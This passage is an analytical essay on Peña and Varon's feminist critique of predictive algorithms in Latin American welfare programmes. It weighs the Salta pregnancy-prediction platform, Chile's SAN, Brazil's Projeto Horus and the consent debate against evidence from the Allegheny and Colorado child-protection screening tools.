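The Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires examined the method, which a Microsoft engineer had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Peña and Varon's summary, the laboratory found that mistakes in the method had made the model seem more accurate than it was. It also questioned the data, which came from what girls told an interviewer. Luciana Ferrer, a researcher at the laboratory, said that many would not feel safe telling the truth about a pregnancy, especially if they had had or wanted an abortion.

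Underreporting also varied between groups, because girls from better-off families could more easily get a safe abortion and the subject was taboo in some communities. The data would therefore include a larger share of the pregnancies in some groups than in others, and the model would rate girls in those groups as higher risk. The laboratory concluded that nobody could use such data to predict future pregnancies. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would have the same gaps.

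A better model could in principle avoid all of these errors, but Peña and Varon's main objections would apply even to a perfect one. The database contained only girls, so the government was looking for the causes of pregnancy in them and leaving out the boys and men involved. Some of the girls were ten years old, and a pregnancy at that age results from sexual violence. For a girl that young, an accurate forecast would in effect predict that someone was going to rape her, and officials would file it under her name. It could help only if they used it to protect her from the rapist, about whom the platform had no data.

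Unlike the Salta system, SAN had high reported accuracy, and most of Peña's criticisms don't depend on its making mistakes. The exception is its skew towards poor families. The obvious technical fix is to collect more data on rich families, but that would extend the surveillance to them.

The Salta predictions had a political use in the abortion debate. Urtubey spoke during the 2018 campaign to legalise abortion, which was then legal only after rape or when the woman's health was at risk. His Ministry of Early Childhood had worked for years with Fundación CONIN, an organisation opposed to abortion. Peña and Varon argue that opponents of reform could present prediction as an alternative to legal abortion, which would be less needed if the state could prevent the pregnancies. The Senate rejected the bill that August, and Argentina legalised abortion up to the fourteenth week in December 2020.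 The timing and the ministry's work with CONIN support their account of how politicians used the platform. Peña and Varon do not claim that the platform influenced the vote, and this evidence doesn't show that it did.

In December 2022 Peña and Varon wrote that the system was in use in the Argentine provinces of La Rioja, Chaco and Tierra del Fuego and in La Guajira, Colombia. For the Argentine provinces, the sources they cite that carry a date are from 2019 or earlier, so they are poor evidence that the system was still in use there in 2022.

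### Projeto Horus

Brazil's Ministry of Citizenship signed an agreement with Microsoft in September 2019 to test an AI tool for Criança Feliz ("Happy Child"), an early childhood programme. The first test city was Campina Grande, in the poor northeast, and staff from Salta's ministry attended the opening meeting. In the agreement, the parties cited Microsoft's experience in Salta as a reason for the project, though the Buenos Aires laboratory had published its critique the year before.

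The agreement provided for a six-month trial, with neither side paying the other. Microsoft accepted no responsibility for whether the tool worked or for any damage. The ministry listed three data sources, all databases of social programmes. Peña and Varon asked the ministry for the error margin and the results. It replied in December 2020 that it had no information about the margin of error, that the agreement had expired and that Criança Feliz was not using the technology. Yet the work plan had made both the ministry and Microsoft responsible for evaluating the results. A Microsoft representative in Brazil had agreed to an interview, but it was cancelled after Peña and Varon sent their questions.

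Projeto Horus seems to have ended at the trial stage. It may have harmed nobody, but the ministry could not show this or say what it had learned from citizens' data.

### "Most of the boxes" and "all the boxes"

Peña and Varon conclude that SAN "ticks most of the boxes" and that the Salta platform and Projeto Horus tick all of them. They don't go through the categories one at a time in the text. The table shows how strong the evidence is for each system.

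| Category | SAN | Salta | Projeto Horus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of the poor | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Embedded racism | Thin | Thin | Missing |
| Patriarchal design | Thin | Strong | Missing |
| Colonial extractivism | Thin on data, missing on minerals | Thin on data, missing on minerals | Thin on data, missing on minerals |
| Neoliberal policies | Strong on targeting, thin on cuts | Thin | Thin |
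| Precarious labour | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Lack of transparency | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

Surveillance is the easiest category to establish. Salta's database covered girls in a poor area, and Brazil's data came from social programmes. SAN's developers had data on children of all classes, but the records were most complete for families who used public services.

The evidence on racism is mostly about what could happen. Salta's officials recorded ethnicity and country of origin, which makes discrimination possible, but Peña and Varon give no results by group. In Chile, officials refused to tell Valderrama how many of the children SAN had flagged were migrants, saying he might be able to identify individuals, though a national percentage would hardly have allowed that.

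The evidence for patriarchal design differs between Salta and Brazil, so judging them together is risky. The evidence from Salta is the strongest in either case study, but it concerns predictions of pregnancy. The Brazilian agreement was about social vulnerability in early childhood, and nothing Peña and Varon quote from it singles out girls. They make no specific argument about gender for SAN, but Valderrama does. SAN's model had many more variables about mothers than about fathers, because public programmes had recorded more about mothers, so a mother's difficulties could affect a child's score more easily than a father's.

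The argument that these systems are extractivist rests partly on unanswered questions. Peña and Varon ask whether Microsoft had access to Brazilians' data and whether it trained its systems on poor people's records. The ministry should have answered, but its silence isn't evidence that Microsoft did either. In Chile, the developers worked with records without names on a protected computer and advised the state to keep ownership of the code. Neither case study traces any minerals to these systems.

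SAN clearly automates targeting. Peña and Varon also argue that it served to cut spending, but this is less clear. *Technology & Human Rights* (2022), from CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, reports that critics had been calling for more state intervention to protect children, to reverse the "hands-off" government of the Pinochet years. Piñera's government created new offices and hired caseworkers and family therapists, and the plan is now to cover the whole country. In Brazil the evidence for this claim is a phrase in the agreement about optimising resources, and for Salta, Peña and Varon offer little beyond the general resemblance.

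Peña and Varon present no evidence about precarious labour in any of the three countries. The 40 cases assigned to each Chilean manager suggest a heavy workload, but they are not evidence about contracts or pay. "All the boxes" is therefore a stronger claim than the case study supports. "Most" is reasonable for SAN only if the categories with little evidence count.

Salta's platform was more transparent than SAN, although it received the harsher verdict. Outsiders could analyze its method in detail because an engineer had put it online. SAN's developers wrote a much more careful report, but Valderrama had to obtain it through an information request. Their code was not public, and the ministry would not say how well the model was performing in the offices.

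## Why the authors ask whether a system should exist before asking whether it is fair

Computer scientists have proposed many mathematical definitions of fairness, such as requiring a model to have equal error rates across groups. In *Not My AI*, Peña and Varon acknowledge this work but think it starts too late. They write that most debate about AI principles is about how to fix a system. They would first ask "Why build it?", "Is it really needed?", "On whose request?" and "Who profits?", and then whether anyone should develop the system at all.

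They do not set the argument out formally, but it has four steps:

1. A fairness measure compares how a system treats people and takes the system's purpose as given.
2. A system can do harm through its purpose, and through the power it gives some people over others.
3. A system can therefore pass a fairness test and still oppress people.
4. So a government should settle the questions about purpose and power first.

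Suppose a city has 80,000 families from an ethnic majority and 20,000 from a minority (all numbers here are invented). Its child-protection office uses a model to score only families on public benefits, 12,000 from the majority and 8,000 from the minority. In each scored group, 5% of families have a child in danger, and the model wrongly flags 10% of the others. The model therefore raises 1,140 false alarms in the majority and 760 in the minority. An auditor who compares the false-alarm rates will pass the model, since both are 10%.

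All 1,900 false alarms fall on families on benefits. Nobody scores the other 80,000 families, so they cannot get one, though some of their children may be in danger too. Across the whole city, about 3.8% of minority families get a false alarm, compared with 1.4% of majority families, because a larger share of minority families claim benefits. The auditor's arithmetic was correct, but before the audit began, someone had already decided to score only families on benefits.

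A fairness researcher could object that the auditor should have compared families on benefits with everyone else, which would have exposed the problem at once. (Unattributed objections here do not come from published critics.) The objection is correct, so the first step holds only for the measures an auditor chooses. But the city could not decide what to do next from that comparison alone. It could equalise the rates by scoring everyone, which would extend the surveillance, or by scoring nobody. To choose, it needs a view on whether the state should score families at all.

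The Salta platform supports the second step, because even if it had perfectly predicted a ten-year-old's pregnancy, it would have treated a future rape as a fact about the girl. Varon and Peña write of systems like this one and Chile's SAN that "there is no bias to be corrected, nor fairness to be reached". They take their first question from Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, who asked which systems deserve to be built and who decides.

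The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a government could ask about purpose and accuracy at the same time. Technical tests can even settle whether a system should exist. The Buenos Aires laboratory that examined Salta's method concluded that nobody could predict pregnancies from such data, and that is enough reason not to build the system. The best reply is a practical warning from Eubanks, which Peña and Varon cite in *Not My AI*, that governments find these tools hard to remove once they have adopted them. Chilean officials thought of auditing SAN for bias a few months into the pilot, after they had already designed local offices around it.

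### Why ethics principles, transparency and data protection fall short

In 2020 Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center found that AI ethics frameworks were converging on eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety, transparency, fairness, human control, professional responsibility and promoting human values. Peña and Varon object in *Not My AI* that none of this consensus comes from a debate about power. They want to dismantle what the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins calls the matrix of domination, the interlocking systems of power that oppress groups. Collins describes four domains of power: institutions, the rules that manage people, the ideas that justify those rules, and everyday dealings between people. A ministry that equalises its AI system's error rates has improved one rule and may have changed nothing else in these domains.

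Transparency has a similar limit. Even if Salta had published its whole database design, the database would still have contained only girls. Data protection law requires an agency to have a lawful basis for using personal data, such as consent or the public interest, and an agency with a signed consent form may not have to explain much more.

Human rights law goes further than this because it requires intrusions into private life to be necessary and proportionate, a test close to the question "Is it really needed?" Peña and Varon can accept the point, since they say only that a human rights approach falls short on its own. Their own research also shows that transparency is useful, since it relied on public information requests.

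### Consent and the power to refuse

Governments often defend their use of people's data by saying that people agreed to it. *Consent to our Data Bodies* (Peña and Varon, 2019) drew on feminist theory to question this kind of consent online, and Peña and Varon later applied the argument to welfare.

Consent can make an act permissible that would otherwise be wrong, whether the act is sex, a loan or the use of personal data, but only if the person was able to refuse. A mother who will lose a benefit she needs if she refuses is not able to refuse, so her signature does not make the state's use of her data permissible. Varon and Peña take this idea from debates about sexual consent. The philosopher Geneviève Fraisse distinguishes consent that a person chooses from consent that she endures, and Sara Ahmed describes subordinate people as "deprived of no".

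Varon and Peña's first example is SISBÉN, the Colombian system that uses surveys to decide who qualifies for social benefits. Citing López's research, they report that people had to let the state share their answers with other databases or risk losing their benefits. The Colombian company that won the contract would get access to a huge database and training from experts at MIT, as part of a plan to build a data analysis market.

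In Chile, families had to sign a letter of acceptance before they could receive support from the programme that used SAN. The letter did not clearly explain how the state would use their data. There was also a sample letter for families who refused, which declared that they had decided "in full knowledge of the potential benefits of this service". Varon and Peña see this as pressure not to refuse. *Not My AI* reports that officials seeking consent did not explicitly mention the risk ranking, which weakens the idea that offices simply wanted proof that families had understood the offer.

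Varon and Peña treat both cases as forced consent, but in Chile the ministry scored children without asking their families. A family that later refused lost the office's support, whereas a Colombian who refused could lose benefits she depended on.

Varon and Peña side with critics who reject the digital consent model altogether, such as the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who treats privacy as a condition of people's surroundings instead of something each person controls. Other critics would keep the model but improve the forms, with clearer notices and a separate choice for each use. Varon and Peña add that an agency often cannot describe what people are agreeing to, because it does not know how it will use the data later.

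This argument may be too broad. If dependence invalidates consent, a state that pays benefits to people on low incomes could never get valid consent to collect the income data it needs. But the law does not always require consent, and may allow an agency to process data in the public interest. Varon and Peña accept this and ask whose interest the system serves. The state also has to check a family's income to pay a benefit, but it does not have to use that record to make forecasts.

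Varon and Peña's solution is collective consent. They point to the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), under which states may not relocate indigenous peoples without their free, prior and informed consent. They would extend this to data and AI systems, with a right to withdraw. Indigenous peoples often have institutions that can answer for them, but the people on a benefits register may have nothing in common except a low income, and Varon and Peña do not say who would speak for them. A majority of those on the register could also approve a system that harms the rest.

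### The Allegheny dispute

Refusing to build a system can also do harm. In 2015 New Zealand's social development minister, Anne Tolley, intervened to stop a study of a model for predicting child abuse, writing "Not on my watch. Children are not lab rats" on the briefing paper. The researchers planned only to compare the model's scores with what later happened to the children. According to *Not My AI*, Tolley was apparently worried that the researchers would identify children in danger and do nothing for them. She was asking about purpose, as Peña and Varon want ministers to do. But the same concern for children in danger may also make it wrong to give up a tool that would have identified them.

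Whether the system should exist is the main issue in the dispute over the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone phones the county's hotline to report possible neglect, the tool scores the family from 1 to 20 for the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years. A screener then decides whether to send an investigator. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any exception.

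Eubanks called the system unjust because it relies on public-service records, but said she was not asking the county to end poverty before improving its services for children. The tool's records include those on jail, probation, mental health and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, according to an Associated Press report on the Pulitzer Center's website. In their report to the Chilean government, the developers called her book an exception to a generally positive trend. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the developers' argument that such records can make predictions more accurate. It also gives the reply from Gerchick and colleagues that this reflects values built into the design, which other people might dispute.

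*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares screeners' decisions with and without the tool, using 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before the county introduced the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Afterward, the gap shrank by about 3 points. The racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%, although this estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

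Mistakes became rarer for both groups. Screeners dismissed 11% fewer reports about Black children whom the state then removed within six months, and 22% fewer about white children in the same situation. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both groups. But investigations that led to no removal became more common among the highest-scoring families, and after the change they still followed 41% of reports about Black children and 36% of reports about white children.

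The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) records that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped develop the tool. The department commissioned a separate evaluation from Stanford researchers. Its summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), reports fewer removals and smaller racial gaps, but attributes them to the tool together with other changes in policy and practice. Critics have reached a different conclusion from the data, including the Human Rights Data Analysis Group in *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023).

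The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Colorado, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Teams of social workers could consult a similar score for a random selection of reported families. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Vaithianathan's centre built this tool too, and the trial is part of her wider research programme, but the result is hard to dismiss because the trial selected families at random and used hospital records.

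In *Not My AI*, Peña and Varon left open the question of how caseworkers behave when they use such software, but feared that they would defer to it. In the trial, the Colorado workers did not simply follow the score. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the workers time looking up a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation.

These findings do not fully answer Eubanks, whose complaint was about class, because the Allegheny evaluations examine race. Grimon and Mills did look at income, and they estimate that low-income children would have faced more surveillance if decisions had been based on the score alone, and that the workers' judgement helped prevent this. Their tool used past child welfare records, so its success does not show that a county needs people's mental health or Medicaid records.

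These findings count against the claim that a child-protection score must make things worse. Peña and Varon can still ask "Why build it?", because the answer differs from place to place. In Allegheny, someone has already reported the family, and the county must decide what to do whether or not it uses software. SAN also ranks children whom nobody has reported, so the state faces a decision about them only because it built the tool. The studies compared scores with screeners working without them, while Peña and Varon want a state that guarantees support as a right.

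Governments that reject a score also need to consider how they will make decisions without it. *AFST Disparities*, an earlier draft of Rittenhouse and colleagues' study, notes that Oregon stopped using its algorithm and California abandoned its plans for one, partly because of concerns about racial equity. If those tools would have worked as Allegheny's did, dropping them may have left some Black families worse off.

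### Other objections

Peña and Varon's picture of technical research is partly out of date, since some researchers now examine a system's purpose. *AI Mismatches* (2025) is about how to find potential harms before anyone develops a system. It compares the Allegheny screening tool with Hello Baby, a programme in the same county that uses predictions to find families with newborns who might benefit from extra resources. A false alarm from the screening tool can help break up a family, and a missed case can end in a child's death. Hello Baby, by contrast, needs only moderate accuracy to be useful.

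*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a similar shift among researchers who study how people use computers. Many of them want to stop predicting what is wrong with families and instead help caseworkers build on families' strengths. One review it cites found tools that predicted risk from how cooperative a family was with caseworkers, when they could have assessed whether the caseworkers' help was working.

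These researchers still mostly expect to build something. Peña and Varon might well object to Hello Baby, because they criticised SAN's developers for proposing to start with newborns.

Almost any software would count as oppressive under the categories on labour and minerals, as the example of automatic enrolment showed. Peña and Varon could reply that a harm is not acceptable just because it is common, but that reply would not help an assessor tell a harmful system from a useful one.

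The framework also doesn't weight its criteria or set a threshold for rejecting a project. An assessor who ticks "most of the boxes" can't tell whether to stop the project or redesign it, and a grave harm counts the same as a slight one. Peña and Varon say the framework is a general guide for questions and "not written in stone". Weights might also tempt a ministry to offset racism with a few points for transparency. But Peña and Varon report their own verdicts as a count of boxes, and a minister eventually has to decide whether to approve the project.

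Keyes and Creel (2022), in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*, complain that feminist critics of AI criticize existing systems more often than they build new ones. They include some of their own work in this complaint and do not single out Peña and Varon. They agree that better representation is not enough, and write that companies used complaints about biased facial recognition to justify bringing more diverse populations under surveillance.

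Keyes and Creel suggest multitask federated learning as a partial alternative to the usual practice of collecting everyone's data in one place and training a model on it. In federated learning, the raw data stay with the users and the training happens across their devices. The multitask version also lets users contribute their own goals. This would reduce the concentration of data and power, but it would do little for a family on SAN's list if the ministry still set the goal, because officials could rank the children without moving their records.

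### What the authors would accept

Peña and Varon do not reject all AI. In *Not My AI*, they hold a presumption against systems that neither expose the powerful nor involve their future users. This also indicates what they would like people to build, although a system that met one of these conditions could still be harmful.

Varon and Peña ask why no government is testing an AI that marks young, rich, white politicians as "predestined" to corruption. They also ask why the tax affairs of the rich stay secret while the poor hand over family and medical data. Their questions point to a double standard, but the corruption AI would be a bad system because it would judge politicians on a forecast, just as Salta judged girls. A program that compared public contracts with politicians' company holdings would be a better way to expose the powerful, because it would look for what they had actually done.

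Peña and Varon recommend following the Design Justice Network's principles on participation, which put the people whom designers usually overlook at the centre of the work. Coding Rights and the scholar and designer Sasha Costanza-Chock created the Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies, a card game for imagining future tools. One of its five decks contains values that came out of workshops with feminists from different regions, such as autonomy, consent, decentralisation and social justice. Peña and Varon hope that players will carry these values from the game into real projects, and they present their work on consent as a first attempt. *Not My AI* describes no working public system that came out of the game, so Keyes and Creel's complaint is still partly justified.

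Varon later came to doubt the term "artificial intelligence". Varon and Egaña Rojas (2024), in *The compost engineers and/sus saberes lentos*, trace its associations to colonial science fiction and to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where twenty male scientists met. They argue that people can call a machine intelligent only by contrast with something they consider stupid. Their diagram of what the term leaves out extends the Oppressive AI framework from particular government projects to the idea of AI. In place of that idea, they offer the figure of the "compost engineer" and a prototype meant to reconnect people with how living things make decisions in the wild.

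This is far removed from the choices a welfare ministry faces. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 report, which ends with the question of what a transfeminist AI would look like. Dropping the term would not have changed much for families in Chile, where officials preferred to call SAN a "targeting instrument" but still used it to rank their children.
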